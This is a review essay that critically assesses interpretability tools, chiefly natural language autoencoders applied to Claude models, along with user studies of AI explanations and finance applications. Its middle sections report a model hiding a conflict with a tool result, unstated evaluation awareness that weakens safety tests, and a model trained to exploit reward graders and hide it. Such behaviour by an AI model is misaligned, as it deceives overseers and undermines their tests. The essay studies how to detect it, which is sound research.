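Lindsey and colleagues had found that Claude Haiku 3.5 plans rhymes in advance. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for the same behaviour in the larger Claude Opus 4.6, using a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", which the model completes with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, the NLA's description mentioned a rabbit several times.

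To check whether this plan affected the rhyme, the researchers edited the description, changing "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese". They ran both descriptions through the reconstructor, subtracted one result from the other, and added a scaled version of the difference to the model's activation at the line break, a technique called steering. This worked about half the time, producing lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse".

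This is reasonable evidence that the activation at the line break influences the rhyme, but weaker evidence for the description as a whole. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that the steering may simply have made the model more likely to write "mouse", because the edited text contained that word. When they replaced the activation with the one reconstructed from the edited description, Opus 4.6's rhyme didn't change, although the same test worked on Haiku 3.5 at the layer where Lindsey and colleagues had located the planning. The description also included a line about "wearing my white jacket", which has no basis in the prompt.

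In the second case, which is closer to a product problem, early versions of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English questions in Russian, Arabic or another language. In five such transcripts, the descriptions mentioned the language well before the model switched to it, and almost never mentioned other foreign languages. One user had mentioned vodka, but the descriptions referred to Russian even before that word, and the model still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a question translated into English with an answer left in its original language, and later found such examples.

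The NLA supplied the idea here, and the training data supplied the evidence. A product manager only needs the second part:

> The model sometimes answers in the wrong language. Some of its training examples paired an English question with a foreign-language answer, which probably taught it to do this.

Nothing in this version depends on believing the NLA. Retraining the model without the faulty examples would show whether "probably" can go.

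In a third case, a rigged tool returned 492 for an arithmetic problem whose answer is 491. Opus 4.6 reported 491 and didn't mention the conflict. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out the answer before it used the tool. An attribution graph supported this: features for numbers ending in 91 were active on the original problem. The descriptions also referred to deception, but not until the answer itself. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues concluded that the model had registered the discrepancy and hadn't been planning to deceive anyone. Someone who saw only the description at that token might have judged the model much more harshly.

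### Tests that the model doesn't mention

A safety test is less informative if the model recognises it and behaves better as a result. Opus 4.6 sometimes writes that it suspects it is being tested. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues investigated whether it can also suspect this without writing it down. They took 50 random positions from the model's response in each transcript, generated a description of the model's activations at each one, and had a language model check the descriptions for references to being tested. They flagged a transcript if at least one description contained such a reference.

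On 10 of 16 evaluations, they flagged more than 5% of the transcripts. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in its written output. They also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations.

Nobody can observe what the model believes, so the researchers changed things that should affect its beliefs. Evaluations produced more flags than ordinary use. Steering the model towards a representation of being tested increased the number of flags, and steering it away reduced it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic reduced the number of flags or left it unchanged, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

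*Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (Šekrst and Geld, 2026) points out that the results would be the same if the activations only encoded that a prompt looks artificial or is formatted like a benchmark. Some of the descriptions counted as test awareness make this quite plausible. One reads "Consistent with swebench task format", which refers to SWE-bench, a well-known set of coding problems. A model could recognise that format without drawing any conclusion about being tested.

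### False statements

Some claims in the descriptions are about the text that the target was reading, so they are easy to check. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract these claims and compare them with the text. A substantial share were false, and that share stayed roughly flat throughout training, even as reconstruction improved. Claims about the general theme were right more often than claims about details. For example, the NLA correctly identified the subject of a passage on Korean historical records but named a source that the passage never mentions.

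Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore advise people to read the descriptions for their themes, give more weight to claims that recur at several nearby tokens, and confirm anything important by another method. This advice is sensible but based on claims about the text. Nobody knows whether claims about what the model is *doing* are false at the same rate, or whether repetition also makes those claims more likely to be true, since a verbalizer that tends to describe models as suspicious could do so at every token.

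NLAs are also too slow to run on every activation in a long transcript. They write about 500 tokens for each one, so researchers can only run them on a sample.

Even unreliable descriptions can be useful to an investigator. An earlier study had trained a version of Haiku 3.5 to exploit flaws in the systems that score its answers, and to hide this. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested whether an auditing agent could find this motive without seeing the training data. According to Anthropic's public announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the agent succeeded 12% to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. That is a large improvement, but an auditor that fails at least 85% of the time can't certify that a model has no hidden motive. The result also depended on the layer, as descriptions from NLAs trained at a later layer often covered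 individual quirks of the model but not the flawed scoring systems behind them.

### Identifying an activation or describing it

Šekrst and Geld's main objection concerns the reward. The reconstructor only needs to identify an activation to rebuild it, and a description can be enough to identify the activation while being wrong about what it does. They imagine a description of an activation that responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", followed by the claim that the model is deciding to soften bad news. If the first part is all the reconstructor needs, as it might be, deleting the claim about softening bad news would not lower the reward. Replacing it with a false claim, such as that the model is estimating the reader's social class, would lower the reward only to the extent that the new words shifted the reconstruction. Šekrst and Geld compare this to a witness who describes a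 suspect well enough for the police to find him, but whose account of what he did that night remains unchecked.

Experimental evidence suggests they are right about the reward. *How robust are natural language autoencoders*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes an NLA for Qwen2.5-7B whose warm start used only implausible statements. It reconstructed activations nearly as well as an NLA with a normal warm start, but 99.3% of its statements were implausible. A high FVE therefore doesn't show whether an NLA is good or useless.

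Chalnev, who independently developed a similar method, used the descriptions to pick the right activation out of 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Chalnev took this mostly as confirmation that the round trip from activation to text and back was working, not that the descriptions were good. Simple linear classifiers were better than the descriptions for sorting the same activations into categories.

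Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found one sign that reconstruction tracks truth. Deleting a true claim from a description worsened the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the effect was noisy. But deleting a false claim related to the text also worsened it more than deleting an unrelated false one. Šekrst and Geld argue that the reconstructor responds to how close a claim is to the text's topic, and that true claims do best because they are usually the closest. This fits the finding that the rate of false claims stayed flat during training, since it should have fallen if the reward favoured true claims.

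Still, the descriptions do reflect what an activation represents. In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) tested the NLAs that Anthropic released for four open models. They combined the activations of single words, as in "king" minus "man" plus "woman", and checked whether the description of the result mentioned the expected word, here "queen". Over about 30,000 combinations, 80% to 87% of the descriptions did, depending on the model, when the activations came from the words' own positions. The subtracted word almost never appeared. The test doesn't address what the model uses an activation for.

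Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded much of the objection. They write that the reconstruction objective doesn't require a description to relate to the activation's content, and that the verbalizer could infer things the activation doesn't contain. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, as they did when they searched the training data for the cause of the Russian replies. Šekrst and Geld think this advice works in the cases where people need it least. Engineers can check a suspicion about wrong-language answers, but if a description suggests that a model on the market has a secret goal, there may be no record of the real goal to compare it with.

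That seems a little too pessimistic, since Šekrst and Geld propose a test that doesn't need such a record. Researchers would edit the claim about the model's purpose and mark it as unverified if the reconstruction stays the same. If the reconstruction changes, they would steer the model with the difference between the two versions, as in the rhyme experiment, and see whether it behaves as the claim predicts. This wouldn't prove that the model has a goal, but it would at least expose claims that don't predict the model's behavior.

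Šekrst and Geld also want reports to separate the words that identify an activation from the claims about its purpose, and to state how often the checkable claims are false. Both changes would help a regulator, who otherwise sees one fluent paragraph.

### What the descriptions help with

Bazzani and Mossing tried to measure directly how useful the descriptions are. (Mossing is also a co-author of the original NLA paper.) In one test, they gave Qwen3-8B 30 multiple-choice questions with the correct answer marked by a black square, followed by one with a wrong answer marked. When Qwen got the last question wrong, the mark may have misled it, or it may have got the question wrong anyway. They checked by removing the mark and asking again. They then had a language model read the NLA's description at the final mark and judge whether the mark had influenced Qwen.

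Customers and regulators ask what a model would have done in other circumstances, and this is one of the two kinds of question on which NLAs improved least. Scores stopped rising after the first 100 of 500 training steps, and none of the changes that Bazzani and Mossing made to the method helped. They suspect that activations contain little information about such hypothetical cases. *Would This Change Your Answer?* (Karvonen and colleagues, 2026), which they cite, found that NLAs were no better than the transcript alone for predicting whether an edit to the prompt would change a model's behaviour. If this result holds more widely, NLAs are unsuitable for telling a rejected customer what would have changed the decision.

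On other tests, long training made the descriptions worse at revealing when a book was written and at naming a plausible method for a maths problem that Qwen had answered without showing its work. Reconstruction kept improving throughout. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had reported that descriptions become more informative as training goes on, and Bazzani and Mossing found the same in the first 100 steps. They suggest that after this point the verbalizer may drop information useful to an auditor to make room for information useful to the reconstructor. They also acknowledge that repeating the original text would satisfy the objective.

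An attempt to reduce false claims was more successful. For the last 50 steps of training, a language model checked the descriptions against the text, and the verbalizer earned extra reward for true claims and lost some for false ones. The descriptions became substantially more accurate. Sensitivity to steering fell, but results on the other tests did not meaningfully decline.

When Bazzani and Mossing trained an NLA for accuracy throughout, its descriptions became vague. One text, a notice about a Korean language programme, mentions Cornell. The ordinary NLA wrongly placed the programme at both Berkeley and "Loyola Chicago". The accuracy-trained NLA wrote "likely university setting involving students or program involvement", which is correct but nearly useless. A company that reports a falling error rate for its explanations should therefore also show some of them.

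The extra reward also leaves out the claims that matter most to Šekrst and Geld, because Bazzani and Mossing instruct the judge to ignore anything it can't check, including claims about "the model's inner state". Readers who see that the descriptions have become more accurate about the text will probably trust them more about the model too, though nobody has shown that this added trust is justified.

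### Training on the results of experiments

Models can also learn to describe themselves from answers that researchers have already checked. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) got these answers from activation patching, which copies activations from one prompt into the model's run on another. For example, a model completes "Paris is the capital of" with "France", but copying in an activation from "Rome is the capital of" may change the completion to "Italy", depending on the word and layers chosen. The researchers ran many such experiments on Qwen3-8B, then trained a copy of it to predict whether the completion would change and what the new one would be.

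Li and colleagues also gave Qwen multiple-choice questions with a line such as "Hint: A", and trained a copy of it to predict what Qwen would answer without the hint. For comparison, they trained Llama 3.1 8B to make both kinds of prediction about Qwen, and asked Qwen without this training to make them too.

| Model making the predictions | Patching: fully correct | Patching: whether the answer changes (F1) | Hints: fully correct |
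|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 64.0% | 80.2% | 83.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, trained | 54.1% | 73.9% | 58.1% |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 5.0% | 24.4% | 8.9% |

A prediction is fully correct only if it gets both parts right. The F1 column averages the scores for changed and unchanged answers. The two were equally common, so a model that always predicted "changed" would score about 33%. Untrained Qwen did worse than that, which suggests it often failed to give a usable answer. Its 5% may partly reflect this. The comparison with Llama is fairer because both models had the training.

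Li and colleagues attribute Qwen's advantage over Llama to "privileged access", meaning that a model can learn to explain its own computations better than another model can. They also suggest a less mysterious explanation, that it helps to have activations similar to those of the model being explained. In a related experiment, Llama 3 8B described features of its successor, Llama 3.1 8B, as well as Llama 3.1 8B did (77.0 and 76.2 out of 100). The much larger Llama 3.1 70B did worse, but nearly caught up (74.1) when they first trained a component to match its activations to those of the smaller model.

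These explanations avoid Šekrst and Geld's objection, at least for the questions the models trained on, because the models learn from the results of experiments that measured cause and effect. Bazzani and Mossing's NLAs stopped improving at judging whether a hint had influenced the model, while the model that scored 83.4% on hints had been trained on almost exactly that question. The set-ups differ too much for a direct comparison, but it may be better to train a model on the question readers will ask than to hope that a general description contains the answer.

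The trained model got at least part of the answer wrong on 36% of the patching questions. Anyone who can run the target model can get the right answer by doing the patching experiment, or can delete the hint and see what happens. Predictions are therefore useful mainly when there are too many questions to test individually. Li and colleagues warn that such explanations "must always be validated against more rigorous techniques in high-stakes scenarios", which would include most decisions a customer is entitled to contest.

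### From the paper to the press

Anthropic published the NLA paper and the announcement on the same day, so readers can easily compare what it told researchers with what it told the public. The announcement is subtitled "Turning Claude's thoughts into text" and introduces NLAs as a method that "does speak for itself—literally".

| Subject | Technical paper | Announcement |
|---|---|---|
| What NLAs produce | "plausible interpretations of model internals" | "Claude's thoughts" as text |
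| A model that broke a rule in a training task | Descriptions "suggest" that it was reasoning about a grader | NLAs "revealed" that it was thinking about how to avoid detection |
| Test awareness | A relative measure, which doesn't show how often the model believes it is in a test | NLAs indicate that Claude "is aware it is being evaluated" on 26% of SWE-bench problems |

The last row is the most misleading. The 26% is the share of SWE-bench coding problems on which at least one of 50 descriptions referred to a test. If every description had the same independent chance of doing so, a 0.6% chance would produce that figure. Anthropic contrasts the 26% with less than 1% of ordinary conversations on claude.ai, but the coding sessions in the paper are a closer comparison. The method flagged 4% of those, and with 50 sessions the true rate could plausibly be as high as 14%.

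The announcement's limitations section warns that the descriptions can be wrong and repeats the advice to read them for themes and corroborate them, but it comes near the end, after the claims about Claude's thoughts.

According to Šekrst and Geld, the Japanese site GIGAZINE then wrote that NLAs convert the thoughts of AI models into language. The Chinese outlet 36Kr ran a headline about an exposed "inner monologue" the day after the announcement. Some commentary was more careful, such as Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* (2026), which took its title almost directly from one of Anthropic's subheadings but also said that training rewards only accurate reconstruction.

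Šekrst and Geld blame the announcement and call the paper careful. That is mostly fair, but the paper's own abstract already goes beyond the evidence when it refers to cases where Claude "believed, but did not say, that it was being evaluated".

They worry that a regulator who has read such coverage will treat a description as a reliable account of the model's thinking, or treat the absence of one as proof that nothing is wrong. The second mistake may be more dangerous. In a test where the model had an opportunity to blackmail an engineer, the NLA method flagged fewer transcripts than the model's written output did. It missed suspicions that the model had openly stated, partly because it sampled only 50 positions from responses thousands of tokens long.

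A version of the SWE-bench result for a regulator could avoid most of these problems:

> We generated 50 automatic descriptions of the model's internal state for each coding problem in a standard test. On 26% of the problems, at least one description referred to a test or benchmark. The same method found such references in 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions. The model may sometimes detect signs of a test without mentioning them. These descriptions can be wrong, and they don't show how often the model believes it is in a test.

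The regulator would probably then ask whether the model behaves worse when it detects no signs of a test. Descriptions of its activations can't answer that, but researchers could compare its behavior on realistic and obviously artificial versions of the same task.

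## An explanation tool tested on novice readers

In *Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA*, Eidt and Feldhus (2026) built ELIA, a web tool meant to explain a language model's internals to non-specialists, and tested it on 18 students. By contrast, Mahale never showed the GPT-2 explanations to readers, and the researchers who automated the labelling of attribution graphs tested their labels with language models and interventions.

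### Three views of one prompt

ELIA explains OLMo-2 7B, an open language model with 7 billion parameters. Its attribution page shows a heatmap of how strongly each word of the text influenced each word of the answer. Users can choose among three ways of estimating this influence, including occlusion, which hides a word and measures the effect.

The function-vector page compares the prompt with 120 known kinds of task, such as naming capitals or translating into German. For each kind, Eidt and Feldhus averaged OLMo's final activations over five example prompts. The page shows which of these averages the new prompt's activation most resembles.

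The third page is a circuit graph whose nodes are features from a transcoder. This transcoder has only 512 features per layer, compared with 30 million in total for Anthropic's Haiku transcoder, so its features are probably much broader.

Qwen2.5-VL-72B, a larger model that can process images as well as text, then receives a picture of each chart and a summary of the data and writes an explanation in ordinary English or German.

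For the prompt "The capital of France is", the attribution page ranks "France" as the most influential word. The function-vector page places the prompt near "country capitals", as expected, since this exact prompt is one of the examples that define the category.

The circuit page should be the most informative of the three, since it is meant to show how OLMo gets from "France" to "Paris". These are the features Qwen's explanation mentions.

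| Part of the model | Feature labels (layer) |
|---|---|
| Early layers | country capitals (4), article usage (7), country-related phrases (8), country-related terms (10) |
| Middle layers | country-related phrases (19 and 20), article structures (21), geographical references (21) |
| Late layers | country names, country-related terms, geographical context, geographical references (all 31) |

Qwen used this list to write an explanation in which OLMo first recognises basic terms and grammar, then relates them to each other, and finally combines everything into an answer. The labels don't fit this explanation very well. "Country capitals" is in the earliest layer listed, a feature for grammatical articles appears as late as layer 21, and "country-related phrases" appears both early and in the middle.

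None of these labels mentions Paris or any other city. According to Qwen, the "country names" feature probably helped to identify "Paris", although Paris is a city. The same labels would presumably fit "The capital of Spain is" equally well. A reader learns only that OLMo was processing something about countries, which was already clear from the prompt.

### What the accuracy check compares

ELIA checks its own explanations and shows users the results. Qwen first breaks its explanation into separate claims. A program then compares claims about numbers with the data behind the chart. For looser claims, such as those about what the early layers do, Qwen itself judges whether the claim is plausible given the data.

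| Page | Explanation of | Claims verified | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution | Saliency heatmap | 59 of 68 | 86.8% |
| Attribution | Integrated gradients heatmap | 56 of 61 | 91.8% |
| Attribution | Occlusion heatmap | 66 of 75 | 88.0% |
| Circuit | Whole graph | 45 of 46 | 97.8% |
| Circuit | Part of the graph | 132 of 137 | 96.4% |
| Circuit | Single features | 120 of 125 | 96.0% |

Some of the claims that passed show that "97.8%" doesn't mean the story about Paris is almost certainly true, although a product manager who saw the figure would probably think so.

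| Claim in Qwen's explanation | Why it passed |
|---|---|
| "The" had an average score of 0.16 and set a formal tone | The score was above a threshold of 0.08 |
| "of" helped ensure that OLMo answered "Paris" | Its average score, 0.15, was above the same threshold |
| Layer 10 has a feature for "country-related terms" | The feature's label is "Identifying country-related terms" |
| The late layers are a "decision-making hub" | Late layers generally combine information |
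| High activations suggest that OLMo was confident | Late layers generally combine information |

In the first two rows, the program checked only the number in each sentence. Nobody tested whether "The" set a formal tone. In the third row, the claim matches the label because Qwen wrote both. The claims in the last two rows passed on the basis of a general belief about how language models work, so they would pass for almost any prompt. The claim about confidence would have been easy to check properly by looking up the probability that OLMo gave to "Paris".

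Eidt and Feldhus recognise the risk of using Qwen to judge its own work, so they use settings that make its judgements repeatable and give it fixed rules to follow. The rules may help, but repeatable judgements can still be wrong in the same way every time.

The circuit explanations may even score higher because the check on them is weaker. A wrong number in a heatmap explanation is easy to catch, but it is hard to think of data that would contradict the claim that early layers "lay the groundwork".

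Even a perfect score would mean only that the explanation matches the analysis. If an attribution method wrongly gave "is" the highest score in the heatmap, an explanation that called "is" the most influential word would pass, and one that correctly named "France" would fail. ELIA's three attribution methods can also disagree, and the program compares each explanation only with its own heatmap.

Eidt and Feldhus did test the circuit analysis against OLMo, in a separate experiment. On example prompts about facts, code and literature, they ablated the features and paths that the tool had picked out. This changed the probability of OLMo's output much more than ablating random features and paths did, which is good evidence that the graphs contain parts of the model that matter for these prompts. But the experiment didn't use the labels or the story, so the result would have been the same if Qwen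 had described every feature wrongly.

An explanation of the France prompt that stays within these results would be much less satisfying:

> Several of the model's internal features were active on this prompt, and their automatically generated labels refer to countries and geography. In tests on example prompts, switching off the features the tool selected changed the output more than switching off random ones. The tool doesn't show how the model produced the answer "Paris".

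### The quiz

The 18 participants were computer science undergraduates, most with little or moderate experience of language models. Each used all three pages, which took about an hour in total, and answered three multiple-choice questions about each one.

Novices scored 0.95 on average, intermediates 0.98 and experts 1.00. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus take this as a sign that the tool made comprehension easier for less experienced people.

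The quiz was too easy to support that. With nine questions, a score of 0.95 means the average novice missed less than half a question. The experts couldn't have scored any higher, so a harder quiz might have shown a large gap between the groups.

The sample is also too small for the lack of a significant correlation to mean much. With 18 people, a correlation must be at least about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. The 95% confidence interval here is roughly −0.2 to 0.7, so the results are compatible with either no advantage for experienced users or a strong one.

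The bigger problem is that no group used the charts without the explanations, so the researchers can't show that the explanations narrowed a gap. The novices might have scored 0.95 anyway. They also frequently relied on the person running the session for context, so some of their understanding may have come from that person.

A small study can include a comparison. *AgentGUI* (2026) reports a study in which eight people answered questions about records of an AI agent's work, using the new interface for one record and an existing dashboard for another. Eidt and Feldhus could have given each student one page with Qwen's text and one without.

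The ELIA study does show which charts people like. Students rated the function-vector and circuit pages significantly higher than the attribution page (p = 0.006). They were enthusiastic about a 3D plot that places the prompt among clusters of similar tasks, but found the heatmap confusing and the main circuit graph overwhelming. These preferences are useful to designers, but the students had no way of knowing which pages were accurate. Such studies often don't go beyond users' reactions to the interface. According to *From Attribution to Action* (2026), a 12-person study of a similar tool, ConceptViz, covered the interface and its usability but not how changing the model's activations affected users' trust or their understanding of the model.

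### Showing users the model's picture of them

Most chatbot users have no reason to care about layer 21 of the model. *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) gives the example of someone asking for relationship advice, who may want to see which of the experiences they described shaped the reply.

In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) present TalkTuner, an early attempt to give ordinary users something of this kind. They built the dashboard for Llama 2 Chat 13B, an open model from Meta. It displayed the model's estimates of the user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status next to the conversation, each with a confidence percentage. Users could correct an estimate and see how the answer changed.

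The guesses came from linear probes, which are simple classifiers that take a model's activations as input. The researchers had language models write thousands of conversations with imaginary users whose age, gender and other attributes were known, then trained the probes to predict these attributes from Llama's activations. On conversations held out for testing, the probes were right 94% to 98% of the time.

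To change a guess, TalkTuner steered the model's activations in ten layers. For each attribute, the researchers tested this on 30 questions whose answers might depend on that attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They generated two answers to each question, for example one with the model steered towards "male" and one towards "female", and asked GPT-4 to tell which was which. It succeeded on 93% to 100% of the questions.

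In one example, Llama at first suggested both direct and connecting flights to Hawaii, but after the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct ones.

Nineteen people then tried the dashboard while asking for advice on an outfit, a trip and an exercise plan. After six turns of conversation, the dashboard's guesses about their age, gender and education were right 78% of the time on average. Over all turns, the guesses were right more often for men (70.4%) than for women (58.6%).

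These percentages compare the dashboard with the person, but when the model guesses wrong about someone, a dashboard that shows the guess accurately will be wrong too. One man saw that the model had guessed he was female, and it was suggesting dresses. The dashboard apparently showed the model's guess accurately, and he needed to know that guess to understand the answer.

Nearly half of the participants found biased behaviour by changing the settings. When one participant set his status to low, his trip to the Maldives went from ten days to eight, and three people got more detailed answers after setting their gender to male. Unlike ELIA's readers, the participants could test an explanation on their own conversation.

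Such a test shows that the model *can* respond to an attribute, but not that the original answer depended on it. The dashboard also used one set of probes to read the attributes and another to change them, because the second set was better at changing the model's behaviour, though slightly worse at reading the attributes. Users were therefore not adjusting quite the same thing they saw on the dashboard.

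Trust in the chatbot rose for some participants and fell for others. Ten linked their trust to whether the guesses about them were right, and some trusted the chatbot less after seeing it stereotype people, which seems like the right reaction. However, 16 of the 19 participants were students or researchers, so other users might react differently.

### More trust, same chatbots

*Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), the closest successor to TalkTuner, had a proper control group. The researchers asked 80 people to write instructions for a chatbot that offers emotional support. About half saw a circular chart predicting their chatbot's traits, such as empathy, sycophancy and toxicity. The researchers calculated these predictions from the activations of a small open model, Llama 3.2 3B, at the end of the instructions.

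People who saw the chart rated its helpfulness 5.98 out of 7 and their wish to see it again 6.05. But they revised their instructions about as often as the control group, writing 1.64 versions on average compared with 1.58, and the two groups' final chatbots had similar predicted personalities. They were also no more confident than the control group that they could predict unintended behaviour.

After using their chatbot, people who had seen the chart rated their trust in it at 5.60 out of 7 on average, compared with 5.13 for the others (p = 0.042). Karny and colleagues conclude that the chart increased trust, but the evidence for this is weak. The chart group was already slightly more trusting before it saw the chart, and the change in trust over the session didn't differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.44). The difference in trust after use was also the only significant result among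 the ten questionnaire comparisons they report.

The researchers acknowledge that the task may have been too easy for the chart to help much. But one participant's experience suggests that the chart can be informative. They had asked for truth and honesty, the chart indicated that the chatbot wasn't prioritizing these, and the chatbot then told them something false.

The predictions were better for some traits than others. The researchers tested them on instructions written to express each trait at five levels. The level accounted for 73% to 90% of the variation in scores for traits such as empathy and toxicity, but only 34% for hallucination, the tendency to make things up. The chart is therefore least reliable for users who want to avoid false statements.

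Other researchers have moved from explaining activations to letting people adjust them. *Steerable Chatbots* (2025) compares ordinary prompting with a preference slider and with preferences that the system infers. *DimSteer* (2026) describes a similar comparison, in which 16 people adjusted the style of a text with sliders. Tools like these can be useful even to people who don't know how the model works.

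### Predicting what the model will do

Readers can answer every question about a chart correctly and still be unable to predict what the model will do next. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested prediction directly. The researchers showed people GPT-4's answer to a yes/no question, with or without GPT-4's own account of its reasoning, and asked them to predict its answer to a related question. For example, participants who knew how GPT-4 had answered "Do all birds fly?" might have to predict its answer to "Do some birds fly?". They were told to predict the model's answer even if they thought that answer was wrong.

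People predicted GPT-4's answers more accurately with the explanations than without them. How much they improved depended strongly on how the researchers had altered the question, so a test with only one kind of alteration could make the explanations look more or less useful than they are.

Hong and Roth also had language models stand in for the human readers. Explanations raised the weaker model's accuracy by about 30 percentage points and the stronger model's by about 15. The stronger model already predicted the answers fairly well without explanations, so it had less room to improve. A result from one stand-in is therefore a poor guide to how much the same explanations would help a product manager. Language models used this way can also bypass the explanation, as the title of *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) indicates.

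### Deciding whether to rely on it

Improving decisions is harder, because the reader has to notice when the model is wrong. Written explanations have mostly failed to improve decisions in recent experiments, although Calderon and Reichart found them in nearly half of the interpretability papers from outside language technology.

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people and published their hypotheses in advance. Participants saw a description of a person and decided whether that person earned more than a certain amount. In another version, they decided whether a student would pass a course. Everyone saw a prediction from GPT-4o, which was right about 70% of the time. Some also saw an explanation in a neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive style.

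None of the explanations made a significant difference to accuracy (p = 0.44), but they made people follow the AI more often (p = 0.03), whether it was right or wrong. The most persuasive explanations didn't reduce accuracy, though the researchers had expected them to. A further analysis suggested that these explanations may have made people slower and worse at telling right predictions from wrong ones.

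People with little experience of AI may be especially vulnerable to misleading explanations. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. When the suggestion was right and their own choice wrong, people without AI experience who saw a written explanation switched 76.7% of the time. When the suggestion was wrong, they were misled into switching 73.3% of the time. These rates are close, so the text gave them very little help in telling good suggestions from bad ones. Experienced users were misled most often by bar charts (59.0%).

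This matters for ELIA, which combines charts with fluent text for novices. Even if novices understand its pages as well as experts do, they may be less inclined to doubt what they read.

Readers don't always notice when an explanation is flawed. *AI Knows Best?* (2025) describes earlier work in which the AI's decision was right but its explanation was faulty. Most people tried to reconcile the two instead of questioning the decision. In the same work, however, explanations that gave causes helped people recognise when the AI was wrong.

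It also helps if people can check the explanation against evidence. Warren, Shklovski and colleagues (2026), in *Show me the evidence*, had 208 people decide whether to accept an AI's verdict on a factual claim or do more research. Everyone could open the two documents behind the verdict. Some saw an explanation of the verdict, others an explanation of why the AI was or wasn't certain, and a control group saw neither.

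| Measure | No explanation | Verdict explained | Uncertainty explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted correct verdicts | 72.8% | 76.1% | 71.4% |
| Accepted incorrect verdicts | 35.5% | 39.5% | 32.1% |
| Rated helpfulness (out of 5) | 3.32 | 3.88 | 3.80 |
| Opened all the evidence | 83% | 57% | 55% |

People found the explanations more helpful, but how often they accepted verdicts didn't differ significantly. They were much less likely to open all the evidence when they had explanations. This did no measurable harm in the study, and some participants used the explanations to spot errors in the AI's logic. Warren and colleagues argue that explanations need not cause over-reliance when the evidence is easy to reach.

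Readers of a circuit explanation have no such documents. ELIA's readers can inspect the graph, but few could tell whether it is right. They would have something closer to evidence if they could change "France" to "Spain" in a text box, predict which parts of the explanation should change, and compare their prediction with what happens.

None of these decision experiments used explanations derived from a model's internals. Such explanations might do better because they could reveal that a model is relying on the wrong thing. To find out, researchers could give one group ELIA's charts alone, a second the charts with Qwen's text, and a third the charts with equally fluent but false text. All three groups would then predict OLMo's answers to new prompts and decide which of its answers to accept. If the third group did as well as the second, the text's accuracy would not be helping readers.

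## Product decisions at a bank and a consumer service

Most people in those studies were students or recruited volunteers, and little depended on their answers. A bank that lets an AI agent place trades has more to lose. Two analysts at Barclays have published experiments on how a bank could use findings about a model's internals, and the Japanese internet company Rakuten has put a detector that reads a model's activations into its product.

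Neither company is known to have made a product decision because of a circuit-level finding. The Barclays analysts looked for important attention heads in one experiment, but their main proposals don't depend on that experiment. Rakuten uses a model's activations without any account of how the model produces them.

### Loans, share prices and credit risk

Tatsat and Shater (2025), in *Beyond the Black Box*, tried several techniques on financial text and believe they were the first to apply mechanistic interpretability in finance. The trade publication Risk.net published a version of the paper in September 2026 (Tatsat and Shater, 2026). Most of the experiments use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that rewrites an activation as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at once.

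| Task | What they found inside the model | Proposed use | Test in the 2025 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completing statements about finance | In GPT-2 small, heads 8.5, 10.5 and 10.7 favour the right word, while 9.4 and 9.6 work against it | Monitor or suppress heads | Patching on short prompts |
| Predicting share prices from headlines | Features for financial terms, ticker symbols and place names | A decision tree whose choices people can read | Labelled headlines |
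| Finding bias in loan notes | Features that respond to biased language | Send flagged notes to a person | Five example notes |
| Deciding when to look up a source | Two features for financial text | Search official filings when these features are weak | One question |
| Rating the sentiment of company news | A feature for credit risk, number 471 | Amplify the feature | Labelled sentences |

The first finding is the closest to a circuit, but a risk manager could not use it. The actual experiment must also have differed from its description. In the example prompt, the two versions differ only in their last word, "increase" or "decrease", which is the word GPT-2 is supposed to predict. GPT-2 processes text from left to right, so its activations before that word are identical in both versions, and copying them across would change nothing.

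Two of the heads also seem to have opposite effects in the two tasks. For the Mary sentence, 9.6 copies the right name into the output and 10.7 lowers the scores of names. In the financial task, 9.6 works against the right answer and 10.7 supports it. A team that suppressed 9.6 to improve financial predictions might therefore make the model worse at something else.

The loan detector is easier to turn into a decision. It calculates what share of a note's active features are on a list of bias-related features, and flags the note if the share is above a threshold. "Applicant is a single mother with irregular income, so high-risk loan" had the highest share, 41%. The detector flagged two other notes, at 40% and 36%, and passed two, at 28% and 25%. All three flagged notes contain "mother" or "female", and the other two contain neither, so a search for those two words would have flagged the same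 notes.

The detector also judges only the wording of a note. A lending model can treat women worse than men even if nobody writes a biased sentence. An accurate summary for the manager would be:

> A prototype flagged three of five example loan notes, all of which mention gender. We don't know how well it works on real applications, and we can't use it to determine whether our lending model treats men and women differently.

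This might justify funding a trial, but not relying on the detector. To find out whether the lending model discriminates, the bank could change the applicant's gender in otherwise identical applications and compare the results.

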